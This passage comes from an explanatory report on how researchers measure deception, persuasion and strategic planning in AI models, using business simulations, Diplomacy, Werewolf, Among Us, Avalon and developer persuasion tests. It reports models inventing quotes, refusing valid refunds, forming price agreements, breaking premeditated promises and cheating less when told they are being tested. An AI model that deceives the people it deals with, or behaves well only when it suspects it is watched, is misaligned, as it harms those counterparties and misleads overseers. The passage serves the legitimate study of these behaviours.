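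False quotes are deception, and so is promising a refund with no intention of paying it. Openly refusing a refund may be unfair, but it doesn't manipulate anyone. A price agreement makes the simulated customers pay more without persuading them of anything, and the models that join it may all understand the terms.

Andon Labs didn't tell the models to do any of this, so the conduct is evidence about propensity. But it did tell them it would judge them solely on their bank balance, so the results show how models behave under that instruction. A business that also told its model to treat suppliers honestly might see fewer lies.

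### One balance for planning and deceit

A model can save $500 by predicting demand and buying in bulk, by bargaining honestly, or by inventing a competing quote. All three add the same amount to its balance, so a higher score for a new model could mean better foresight, better bargaining or more lying.

Lying doesn't seem necessary for a high score. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied, yet it earned far more than Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, both of which lied. GPT-6 Sol lied and earned nearly as much as Astra, but the models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much Sol gained from lying. Andon Labs says that top performers use their tools steadily throughout the year and get good prices, either by negotiating or by finding better suppliers. Most of the reported lies occur during negotiations.

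The logs contain much of what researchers would need to divide the profit by source. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a benchmark with vending machines at several sites, reports that the team behind Business Arena, another business simulation, already attributes gains and losses to individual actions. For Vending-Bench, researchers could find each purchase that followed a false claim, compare the price with what an honest buyer would have paid, and multiply the difference by the quantity. They could then add up the refunds that the model owed and didn't pay.

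Suppose a model makes $9,000 in a year. It gives a new supplier a false quote and buys 2,000 sodas at $1.00 each instead of $1.35, saving $700. It saves another $240 by refusing 80 valid refunds of $3 each. Dishonesty accounts for $940 of the total, and honest trade for the remaining $8,060. But if the new supplier would have charged an honest buyer $1.05, the lie saved only $100, and dishonesty accounts for $340.

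Because the suppliers are simulated, researchers could measure how much the false claim affected the price. They could return to the moment before the email, remove the claim, and generate the supplier's reply many times. This would not measure what the model did with the savings. Money saved in the first week can buy stock that earns more money, so it is worth more than money saved in December.

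Measuring the full effect would require replaying the rest of the year many times. If balances typically vary by $1,500 between runs, reducing the margin of error to $300 would take about 200 runs with the lie and 200 without it. A year with Opus 5.5 costs $476 in fees, so 400 full runs would cost about $190,000. Starting each run from a saved point would cost less, especially if that point is late in the year.

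Even a perfect division of the money wouldn't separate the skills used to earn it. Inventing a price history took strategic planning, because Opus 5.5 had to work out which figures the supplier would believe and how it would respond. In the July Arena round, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). It may have planned from the start to break the agreement, or it may have changed its mind when it saw a chance to sell more. Readers of the log could tell which only if the model had written down its reasons. Lying is also more profitable with a simulated supplier that accepts every claimed quote than it would be with a wholesaler who asks for proof.

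### Does the model think it is playing a game?

A model that believes its suppliers are programs may regard a false quote as a bluff in a game. It may also behave better than usual because it suspects researchers are watching. Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled from the published paper how the simulation sets its prices and sales. 新智元 reported that the model suspected supplier failures and customer complaints were tests. It placed small orders, missed bulk discounts and paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributed only part of the model's poor result to this caution.

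In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when told in the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Telling Fable 5.1 the same thing made little difference (57% against 53%). The author calls the work very tentative, and the task didn't involve selling anything. Still, the results suggest that a newer model could lie less in Vending-Bench because it is better at recognising tests, rather than because it would treat real suppliers more honestly.

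Testing models on real businesses partly avoids this problem, though a model may still suspect a test, and any lies would affect real people. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. Eight of the listed businesses had each made zero to four sales and lost money.

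## Diplomacy: planning and talk in one game

In Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, players need both good moves and help from others. A win, like a Vending-Bench balance, can therefore come from planning, influence or both. But the two skills are easier to tell apart in Diplomacy, because researchers can record what players meant to do before they talked, what they said, and what they did afterwards. Meta's program Cicero scored twice as high as its human opponents in 2022, yet a later study found it less persuasive than the people it played. General-purpose models now also play the game, without a separate planning program.

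### How the game works

Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. A player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn, the players negotiate in private and then submit secret orders, which all take effect at once. There are no dice, and no agreement is binding.

Every army or fleet has a strength of 1, and a neighbouring unit, even another player's, can add 1 by supporting it. Suppose Germany wants to move a fleet into Sweden, where Russia has a unit. The attack fails at 1 against 1 unless another unit supports it, but succeeds at 2 against 1 if England's fleet in Norway does so. Germany therefore has to persuade England to help and judge whether England will keep its word. England has to consider whether a German fleet in Sweden will attack Norway next.

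### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero's two main parts. A planner predicts what every player will do and picks Cicero's moves. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on messages from about 40,000 human games, writes Cicero's messages to the other players.

The planner starts from a model that imitates people. Given the board and the conversation so far, this model estimates how likely a player is to choose each move. The planner then adjusts the estimates for self-interest. For each player i, it looks for the policy πᵢ, a set of probabilities over moves, that maximises

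U = u(πᵢ) − λ · D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here u(πᵢ) is how well the player can expect to do, given how the others are likely to play. The imitation model's forecast is τᵢ, D measures how far πᵢ departs from it, and λ sets the penalty for departing. If we hold the other players' behaviour fixed, the solution is to multiply each move's forecast probability by e^(value/λ) and rescale the results to add up to 1.

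Suppose England has promised to retreat, and the imitation model gives an 80% chance that it will and a 20% chance that it will attack. Attacking is worth 0.1 more to England. With λ = 0.1, the planner lowers the chance of a retreat to 60%. With λ = 0.05, it lowers it to 35%. Cicero therefore gives less weight to a promise when the other player would gain by breaking it, though it doesn't try to detect lies directly. The values come from a function that Cicero learned by playing against itself, and they reflect a position's long-term prospects.

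The planner then gives the language model an "intent", made up of moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. Cicero's moves are the ones it actually plans to make at that moment. The recipient's are whichever of that player's reasonably likely moves would be best for Cicero. The planner recalculates these moves whenever Cicero sends or receives a message. Filters remove most nonsense, as well as messages that would harm Cicero's plan, such as one that warns an enemy of an attack.

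In one test position, Cicero played France and offered England a truce. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would withdraw, and pulled back its own fleet. When England replied that it couldn't trust France, Cicero predicted an attack and struck first. When England asked for two positions in return for peace, Cicero moved the fleet but kept its armies in place.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league, where its opponents didn't know they were playing a program. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for the 82 people it faced, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues note that Cicero considered only how its messages would affect the current turn's moves, not how they might build or damage a relationship over the rest of the game.

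### Winning without persuading

The league results don't show whether Cicero won through its moves or its messages. To find out, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 games that mixed people with copies of Cicero (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024). Before each round of talks, the human players entered their planned moves, and the researchers logged Cicero's intent. A program then extracted the moves proposed or promised in each message and compared them with the final orders.

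A player counted as persuaded if she made a move that someone had suggested and that she hadn't already planned. A player broke a commitment by promising a move and not making it. Human players also marked which of their own messages were lies and which incoming messages they suspected were lies.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It filled 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 if everyone had been equally good. As Austria, it finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, against 1.0 for people playing the same country. Its messages were less impressive:

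| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People and Cicero attempted persuasion at about the same rate, in around 8% of messages, but people's attempts to persuade other people succeeded about twice as often as Cicero's. People also lied more to Cicero than to each other, marking 273 of roughly 5,150 messages to Cicero as lies (5.3%), compared with 45 of 2,276 to other people (2.0%). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players expected Cicero not to hold a grudge. People suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, about twice the rate for human messages, even though Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did.

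Some of the persuasion gap may have other causes. The players knew that a program was taking part and became good at identifying it, so they may have rejected suggestions they would have accepted from a person. Cicero also tends to propose moves that the recipient is already likely to make, and a suggestion that matches an existing plan doesn't count as persuasion. The figures on broken commitments are less reliable than those on persuasion, because only about half of the automatically flagged cases were real, compared with 81% for persuasion.

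Cicero was clearly winning without being unusually persuasive. A player with a good planner can take advantage of moves others would make anyway. Strong play is also possible without talk. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an expert credits Diplodocus, Meta's program for the version of the game without messages, with raising the level of play.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model to label eight tactics in games between people, including reasoning, apologies and compliments. Players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more supply centres that year. The strongest correlation, for discussing specific moves, was 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in gains. This correlation may not reflect persuasion, since a player with a promising attack also has more to discuss.

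### General-purpose models at the board

In June 2025, the media company Every launched a series of Diplomacy games in which language models chose the moves and wrote the messages. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 models. Seven competed at a time, and each could send up to five messages per negotiation phase. According to the makers' launch post, Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy*, OpenAI's o3 won by lying and betraying its allies, while Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when losing. These are the organisers' impressions of games with changing line-ups, so they don't show how much o3's lies contributed to its wins.

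In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison. Each model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, in games that ended by 1925. The score adds years survived, supply centres held at the end, and a bonus for winning early. If we count years from 1900, a model that survives to 1925 with 10 centres scores 25 + 10 = 35, and one that wins in 1920 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 5 = 48.

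The highest average score was 41.2 for o3, followed by 40.6 for Kimi-K2 and 39.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The lowest was 29.4 for Gemma 3 12B. The leaders' margins of error are about 3 points, so their order is uncertain. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.9 points more than the older Llama 3.3 70B, which is no clear improvement. The scores had a correlation of 0.65 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, so much of what the game measures may be general capability.

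Prompts also had a large effect. Models often ordered their units to stay where they were, which rarely wins a game. Three successively more aggressive prompts cut Mistral-Small's share of such orders from 58.9% to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won 3 of 10 games with the original prompt and 9 of 10 with the most aggressive one. Scores from different prompts therefore can't be compared.

The peer-reviewed version by Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) covers the same mid-2025 models. Newer models have played a two-player war game described in *Age of LLM* (2026). They sent 1,804 free messages but accepted only 3 of 46 proposed ceasefires and 1 of 14 peace offers. A two-player game has no third party to ally against, so talk is less useful than in Diplomacy.

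### Counting broken promises

Duffy and colleagues also measured how often four of the models broke promises. One copy of GPT-4o looked for promises in France's messages, and a second checked whether France's next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. These rates can't be compared with the rates of around 1% in the Cicero study, which are broken commitments as a share of all messages, including those without a promise.

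Some of the models' broken promises were probably mistakes rather than deceptions. The models broke 66–76% of their promises to support another unit, but only 10–30% of their promises to stay neutral. A model can stay neutral by doing nothing, whereas support requires a correctly written order for the right unit, and 6–14% of the models' orders were invalid. The check on the judges was also weak, because it compared GPT-4o with itself at different settings instead of with people.

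In one game, Kimi-K2 threatened Italy with war unless it withdrew two armies. Italy complied, but Kimi-K2 invaded about a year and a half later. Kimi-K2's private diary shows that the invasion was deliberate, but not whether it was already planning to invade when it made the threat. After each round of talks, the harness prompts models to write down which agreements they intend to keep. Researchers could use these notes to distinguish promises that were false from the start from those broken because of a later change of mind or a failed order.

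*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* avoids most of the problem by using simple, single-round games. Each model announces an action and then chooses in private, so a mismatch is easy to identify. The researchers also classify each broken promise by whether it helped or harmed the model and the group.

### Swapping the planner and the speaker

Researchers could separate the effects of planning and talk by pairing an old and a new planner with an old and a new speaker, then testing all four combinations against the same opponents. The table shows invented results, measured in average supply centres.

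| | Old speaker | New speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Old planner | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| New planner | 7.0 | 9.0 |

The new planner adds 3 centres on its own, and the new speaker adds 0.5. Together they add 5, so 1.5 centres come from the combination. A good speaker is more useful when the planner chooses the right things to ask for, so we can't credit those 1.5 centres to either skill alone.

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested half of this design by varying the messages and keeping the planner the same. They ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages while four stayed silent. Depending on the game, the three sent Cicero's usual messages, only its messages about moves, or random messages from old human games. Copies that sent messages about moves did best, but their advantage over copies that sent random messages was only 0.2 centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9).

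An average player holds just under five centres, so the interval includes both no benefit and a gain of nearly a fifth. Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres, but every copy had the same planner, so this difference reflects a better starting position rather than better planning. The listeners were also copies of Cicero, which were harder to persuade than people, so good messages might gain more centres against human players.

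Changing the planner while keeping the messages is harder, because the messages contain the plans. If Cicero promised in the old messages to stay out of Sweden, but the new planner's best move is to take it, Cicero must either break its promise or make a worse move. Researchers could instead keep the same language model and let it write new messages for each planner, but a better planner would also choose better requests, so the language model could seem more persuasive without arguing any better. In Bakhtin and colleagues' tests, experts rated 37% of messages as high quality when the language model received the planner's intents, compared with 29% when it received only the board and the conversation.

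General-purpose models have no separate planner to replace, but the harness built by Duffy and colleagues allows a similar swap because it asks for messages and orders in separate steps. According to the instructions for the summary written after the talks, a model choosing orders sees the latest messages only through that summary, which it wrote itself. One model could therefore negotiate and write the summary, and another could choose the orders.

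Duffy and colleagues also tried removing all messages. o3 led Kimi-K2 by 0.65 points with messages, which could easily be chance, and by 3.1 points without them. They suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to attack them, but the result doesn't show that talk held o3 back. The reported p-values imply a standard error of about 2.8 points for the change in o3's lead, which is more than the change itself (2.45).

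Another experiment kept the position fixed and compared ways of persuading. Every other country began as Turkey's enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of talks to improve relations. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most successful persuaders. Keeping the position fixed removes most of the effect of differences in how well the models move their units. But Mistral-Small played all the targets, and persuasion counted as successful if a target described Turkey as less of an enemy, even if it didn't change its moves.

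A full swap would also need many more games. With 60 games for each kind of message, Wongkamjan and colleagues could measure the effect of talk only to within about 0.7 centres. Narrowing that to 0.2 would take about 735 games for each kind. At $12.50 a game, the price for o3 in 2025, testing all four pairings would cost about $37,000 if results with general-purpose models vary as much.

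## Games with hidden roles

In Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team, unlike in Diplomacy, where everyone knows which country each player controls. The hostile players know who their partners are, while the majority has to identify them from what people say and do, and then vote. A model can play either side, so researchers can measure both how well it deceives and how well it catches deceivers. Among models released up to April 2025, newer ones won more often as deceivers but showed no such trend as detectors. Wins also depend on reasoning, record-keeping and the quality of the opponents.

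### How the games work

In Werewolf, the wolves choose a victim each night. Each day, all the players discuss who the wolves might be and vote to eliminate someone. The villagers win by eliminating every wolf, and the wolves win once the villagers no longer outnumber them. Some villagers have special powers. The Seer learns one player's role each night, and the Witch has one potion that saves a victim and one that kills a player.

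Avalon has secret missions instead of murders. In the five-player version, three players are good and two are evil. A leader proposes a team, everyone votes on it, and the team's members secretly choose success or failure. One vote for failure makes the mission fail. The good side needs three successful missions out of five, but it still loses if the evil side can then identify Merlin. Merlin is a good player who knows who is evil and has to guide the others without revealing his role.

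Among Us takes place on a spaceship. Crewmates complete tasks in different rooms while impostors try to kill them unseen. When someone reports a body, the survivors discuss it and vote on whether to eject someone. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting all the impostors, and impostors win by matching the crewmates in number.

### A round as the werewolf

Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* uses six-player Werewolf games in which one model plays both wolves and another plays all four villagers. It records each player's private reasoning alongside its public statements.

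In one game, Kimi-K2 played a wolf called Hugo. The wolves attacked Alice during the night, but the Witch saved her, so in the morning the players learned only that nobody had died. Hugo tried to sound like a thoughtful villager by analysing the wolves' strategy, and asked why they had chosen Alice. Alice pointed out that only the wolves and the Witch could know she was the target.

Hugo then claimed to be the Witch. He said he had saved Alice and kept quiet to avoid becoming a target. In its private reasoning, Kimi-K2 noted that the real Witch might stay silent for the same reason, and that if she contradicted Hugo, he could accuse her of lying to save herself. Many of the villagers accepted the story, and the real Witch had to use her killing potion to end the deception.

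The false claim was both deception and strategic planning, because Kimi-K2 had considered how the Witch would respond. Kimi-K2 needed the claim because it had lost track of which facts were public, a mistake that involved neither deception nor planning. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the same mistake in another game, and the villagers, played by GPT-5, caught it at once. A newer model that kept better track of who knows what would win more games as a wolf, even if it was no more persuasive.

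### Ratings for deceiving and detecting

Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn wins and losses into a number. The gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger side will win. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, adapted the system to an impostor playing against a group of crewmates. If the impostor's rating is Rᵢ and the crewmates' average rating is R_c, the impostor's expected chance of winning is

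E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_c − Rᵢ)/400))

After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the impostor's expected chance of winning. For example, an impostor rated 1500 has a 36% chance of beating crewmates who average 1600. A win raises its rating to about 1520, and a loss lowers it to about 1488.

Each model also gets a separate rating for its games as a crewmate, because a single rating could hide a large difference between the two roles. A model that wins 80% of its games as an impostor and 40% as a crewmate might get the same overall rating as one that wins 60% in each role. The deception rating is more relevant to the risk of manipulation, while the detection rating suggests how useful a model might be for catching other models' lies.

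However, the two ratings don't share a scale. If the rules favour impostors, the average model will have a higher rating for deceiving than for detecting. Researchers therefore have to compare each model with others in the same role.

In Foaster's games, GPT-5 had a rating of 1508 as a wolf and Grok-4-fast-reasoning had 1242. Six other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, had ratings between 1103 and 1172. Against villagers that Kimi-K2 would beat half the time, GPT-5 should win about 88% of games. Each pair of the seven models in the first round played only ten matches, so each model had about 30 games as the wolves. That gives a margin of error of roughly 125 points, so the order of the six lower-rated models is uncertain.

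A later version of Kimi-K2 was rated 1172, almost the same as the original's 1168, but it deceived the other players differently. It made fewer bold false claims and more often voted against its own partner to gain the villagers' trust.

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data science platform, run a public competition called Game Arena, which added Werewolf in February 2026. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash took the top two places. Google makes both models and helps run the competition, although its *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that the game code is public and every model plays many matches against every other. The Werewolf leaderboard gives each model one rating for both roles, so it doesn't show whether the Gemini models were better at deceiving or at detecting.

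### Newer models in Among Us

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games of Among Us with 18 models popular in April 2025. Each game had two impostors and five crewmates, and models were assigned to these roles at random. The models received the rules but no examples of how to deceive.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than the others as impostors. As crewmates, they were about as good as smaller models and models without reasoning. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso plotted the ratings against release dates and found that newer models had higher ratings for deception but not for detection.

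The scoring may account for part of this contrast. An impostor has one partner, while a crewmate has four, so a single strong player affects the crewmates' result less. Because the teams mixed models at random, detection ratings would vary less than deception ratings even if the models differed equally in both skills. Games in which all the crewmates are copies of one model would avoid this. In 400 such games between two models, the larger Llama 3.3 won more often as the impostors and the smaller Phi-4 won more often as the crewmates. This fits the main result, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

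The names of the ratings also overstate what the ratings measure. Crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without detecting anyone, and impostors can win by acting when nobody is watching. There is some evidence that the improvement is in talking. *Lies We Can See* (2026), which introduces another version of Among Us, cites a 2023 study of a similar game, Hoodwinked. In that study, stronger models deceived better mainly because they were more persuasive in discussion, not because they acted differently.

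Talk had less effect in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026), a study of 1,100 games of Among Us in which Llama 3.2 played every role. The impostors rarely told outright lies. They mostly equivocated, for instance by giving vague or hedged answers that nobody could later prove false. They equivocated more when under suspicion, but doing so wasn't reliably linked to winning. Crews that voted out more players were more likely to win, while those that held more or longer discussions were not. The results come from one older model, so they may not apply to stronger ones, but they show that winning as an impostor isn't proof of skilful deception.

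Foaster measures the effect of talk more directly by asking players how they intend to vote before and after each message. Asking a judge model who was manipulated is less reliable. In *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026), some agents try to lure others off their route through a simulated New York. Three judge models agreed fairly well on how directly an agent had pursued its goal (0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on how susceptible the agent was to manipulation (0.20).

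### Patience and memory in Avalon

An evil player in Avalon can let an early mission succeed so that the others trust him with a later one. This combines strategic planning with manipulation, because he gives up an immediate gain for a better chance to deceive them later.

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) reports 188 games in which GPT-5.1 played all the roles. Eighteen of them compared low, medium and high reasoning effort, with six games at each level. Evil players let early missions succeed in none of the low-effort games, five of the medium-effort games and four of the high-effort games. The result at low effort was probably partly due to chance, because the same tactic appeared in 27 of 76 other low-effort games with five players. Still, the combined rate of 75% at medium and high effort is substantially higher than the 36% in those other games. The model was the same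 at every level, so a new generation could look like a more patient deceiver simply because researchers tested it with more reasoning.

In most of the games, the players could also draw on earlier ones. After each game, they learned everyone's role and wrote notes about one another to read in later games. In a series of 50 games, the two players with the best reputations after game 20 later got 46% more places on missions than the two with the worst. All five players were the same model, so these reputations didn't reflect differences in ability and probably came from chance, such as who had been dealt good roles. Researchers who compare models over repeated games therefore need to clear the players' memories or give every model the same history.

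### Finding the cause of a loss

Suppose a model playing a villager hears Hugo reveal that Alice was the wolves' target, but votes against Alice anyway. The model may have missed what Hugo's slip implied, understood it but named the wrong suspect when asked, or correctly named Hugo and still voted against Alice. These failures lead to the same game result but need different remedies.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) presents a way to separate such failures. It tests Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss on simple two-player games, on a form of poker and on The Chameleon. In The Chameleon, every player except one knows a secret word. All the players give a one-word clue, then vote on who doesn't know the word.

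The researchers trained a simple program, called a probe, to predict a hidden fact, such as which player is the chameleon, from the numbers a model computes internally just before it acts. They also asked the model about the same fact in words. They then compared the model's move with the best move given the probe's prediction.

The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five tests, and models often held useful information that they didn't report. Choosing the best action for the beliefs that the probes found would have increased the models' payoffs in about 95% of games. Adding those beliefs to the prompt didn't consistently help, which suggests that the models were poor at turning beliefs into actions. In one example game, action B has a higher payoff than action A whatever the opponent does, so playing A is a bad choice regardless of the model's beliefs.

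A probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model can use it. The 95% figure may therefore overstate how much of the problem lies in choosing. The method also requires access to a model's internal computations, which outsiders don't have for models such as GPT-5. For those models, outside researchers can only ask the model what it believes and compare its answer with its vote. That comparison would still help show whether a new model wins more because it draws better conclusions or because it acts on them more often.

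### Lies that models planned in advance

In Diplomacy, researchers could not always tell whether a model making a promise already meant to break it. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by asking each model for a private plan before every public announcement. The models played in groups of five for ten rounds, and in each round they chose their actions after seeing one another's announcements.

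If a model privately plans to catch five fish from a shared lake, announces that it will catch two and then catches five, the researchers count the broken promise as premeditated. If it plans and announces two but catches five, they count it as impulsive. The plans are only what the model wrote down, so they may not reflect how it reached its decision.

In the games where models broke promises most often, they had planned to do so more than 90% of the time. But no model was generally honest or dishonest, so a ranking based on one game could easily be reversed in another. In groups of its own copies, Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its promises in one game and 61.9% in another. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10.2% to 98.6%.

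A broken promise also doesn't always harm anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, five players split a restaurant bill equally. Each does better by ordering an expensive meal, but they all do better if everyone orders a cheap one. GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick both broke their promises in more than 96% of cases. The GPT-5.2 players ordered expensive meals and earned 2.00 points each. The Llama players helped the group by ordering cheap meals after announcing expensive ones, and earned 2.99 points each.

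Behaviour also changed with experience. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every promise in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, but only 6% in the second, after it had seen the results. In later rounds, it broke between 12% and 28%. A single-round test would have made it look far more deceptive than it was over the full game.

### Why ratings from different years don't match

An Elo rating describes a model's results against a particular pool of opponents. If the pool gets stronger, an unchanged model loses more often and its rating falls. A 2026 model rated 1500 against its contemporaries may therefore be much better than a 2025 model with the same rating against older models. The rating also depends on the opponents' particular weaknesses. When the real Seer exposed Grok-4 as a wolf in one of Foaster's games, Grok-4 claimed to be the Seer itself and won the vote against GPT-OSS villagers. But Qwen3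 villagers noticed that Grok-4's two wolves always defended each other, and eliminated both within a day.

Newer models may also have learned more about the games in training. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso think models probably learned from text about Among Us that deception helps to win it. Researchers could test for this by changing the games' names and settings, as they did with Blocksworld. Sobotka and colleagues presented The Chameleon as a search for a corporate spy and got similar results about the models' beliefs, but they didn't compare how much older and newer models rely on familiarity with a game.

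The rules of these games also permit lying, and a wolf who tells the truth about its role loses. The ratings therefore measure a model's ability to deceive, not its propensity to do so. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with no deceptive role. Four players choose among four rooms, three of which contain food. A player alone in a room with food gets two points, and two players who share one get one point each. A player who chooses the fourth room loses a point. Only one player knows which room is dangerous, and the others don't know that anybody does. The informed player can still get the top score honestly, by warning the others and agreeing on who goes where.

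Eight recent models nevertheless acted deceptively in 73% of games. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 6%, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every game. The definition of deception is broad enough to include staying silent about the danger, which was Grok 4.6's most common behaviour. Claude Opus 5 proposed the dangerous room to another player in 90% of its games. More capable models from the same developer weren't consistently more honest. When the researchers told all the players that one of them knew which room was dangerous, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. A model's propensity to deceive therefore depends on the situation, and a wolf rating can't predict it.

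In all these studies, the players who had to spot the lies were also models, so a higher deception rating doesn't show that a model has become better at deceiving people.

### Fixed opponents

Researchers can make ratings from different years comparable by including the same unchanged players, or anchors, in every round of tests. Müller and Müller (2026) use three simple programs as anchors in *Cattle Trade*, a game that combines auctions, bargaining and bluffing. Players collect sets of animal cards and can challenge each other for an animal by offering money cards face down. Some money cards are worth nothing, so three cards could be worth 150 coins or zero. The opponent must accept the offer unseen or make a hidden counter-offer, and the higher offer wins the animal.

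Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite won none of its 28 games against the three programs, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite won 14 of 28 with the same prompt and settings. The programs followed the same rules throughout, so this is much better evidence of improvement than two ratings from different pools. It isn't evidence of better bluffing, though, because Müller and Müller found that careful, efficient spending was more closely associated with success than any single skill. Weak models bid against themselves or started challenges when they had no money. One of the programs, which keeps track of every card and coin it has seen, ranked above six of the seven language models.

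Such programs can't judge a speech, so anchors for Werewolf would have to be language models that researchers keep unchanged, including their prompts and settings. Open models are the safest choice, because developers can withdraw or update the models they host themselves. The anchors would play all the villagers and the tested model would play the wolves to measure deception, and they would swap sides to measure detection.

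Suppose the anchors have a fixed rating of 1500. A 2025 model wins half of its games against them as the wolves, and its 2026 successor wins 76%. Their ratings are then 1500 and 1700, even if the two models never play each other. With 100 games each, the margin of error would be about 70 points for the older model and 80 for the newer one, so the improvement would be clear. Researchers would need anchors of several strengths, because if a model wins every game against one anchor, the results set no upper limit on its rating. They would also need different kinds of anchor, because a new model may only have found a trick that works on one of them.

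## Developers' persuasion tests from release to release

Anthropic and OpenAI have tested persuasion more directly than Werewolf does, since winning that game also takes other skills. In their tests, models write arguments for people to rate or try to talk another model into doing something. Anthropic found that each generation of Claude up to 2024 was more persuasive than the one before. OpenAI's scores in two games with simulated targets rose steeply between September 2024 and February 2025, but OpenAI changed the tests so often that few of the scores are comparable. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its safety framework. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later.

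### Arguments by three generations of Claude

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, a study of five models from three generations. The researchers picked 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as the ethics of space exploration, and wrote two opposing claims about each. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in its favour, and rated their support again. The score is the average change in rating.

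The models wrote their arguments from four prompts. One called for a compelling case, another for a mix of rhetorical techniques, and a third for logical reasoning. The fourth allowed the model to make up facts and sources.

Persuasiveness scores rose with each generation, among both the small models (Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku) and the large ones (Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus). Claude 3 Opus was about as persuasive as the human writers, who competed for a bonus but weren't experts in persuasion. All the models argued for the same claims, from the same prompts and at about the same length, so the scores are comparable across generations. The effects were small, and most participants either kept their rating or raised it by one point.

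Arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, hardly changed participants' views, so careless answers probably don't explain the results. But Anthropic concedes that some participants may have reported a change of mind because they thought the researchers expected one. The test with plain facts can't rule this out, because someone eager to please might still refuse to deny that water freezes at 0°C.

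The prompt that let the model invent evidence produced the most persuasive arguments overall. Anthropic averaged the results of all four prompts, so a newer model could score higher either by reasoning better or by inventing more believable evidence.

Anthropic also tried using models in place of the participants, but the models' ratings didn't match people's well. Anthropic suggested that models may favour their own arguments or agree too readily with whatever they read. Models used to simulate the targets of persuasion could have the same faults.

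### OpenAI's writing tests

OpenAI included persuasion among the four risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. It rated each new model low, medium, high or critical on every risk. OpenAI could release a model only if the rating after safety measures was medium or lower, according to its *Deep research System Card* (2025), one of the documents that developers publish about the testing of new models.

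One of OpenAI's tests, ChangeMyView, takes its name from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The tested model writes a reply to a real post. Human graders then see the post with either the model's reply or a persuasive human reply from the forum, and rate how persuasive the reply seems from 1 to 5. The score, based on 3,000 ratings, is the probability that a randomly chosen reply by the model has a higher rating than a randomly chosen human reply. The test doesn't measure whether the graders change their own minds.

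In another test, models write short political messages for social media, and people choose the more persuasive of two messages. The score is how often a model's message beats one by GPT-4o. The table gives the results for both tests.

| System card | ChangeMyView | Political win rate against GPT-4o | Break in the series |
|---|---|---|---|
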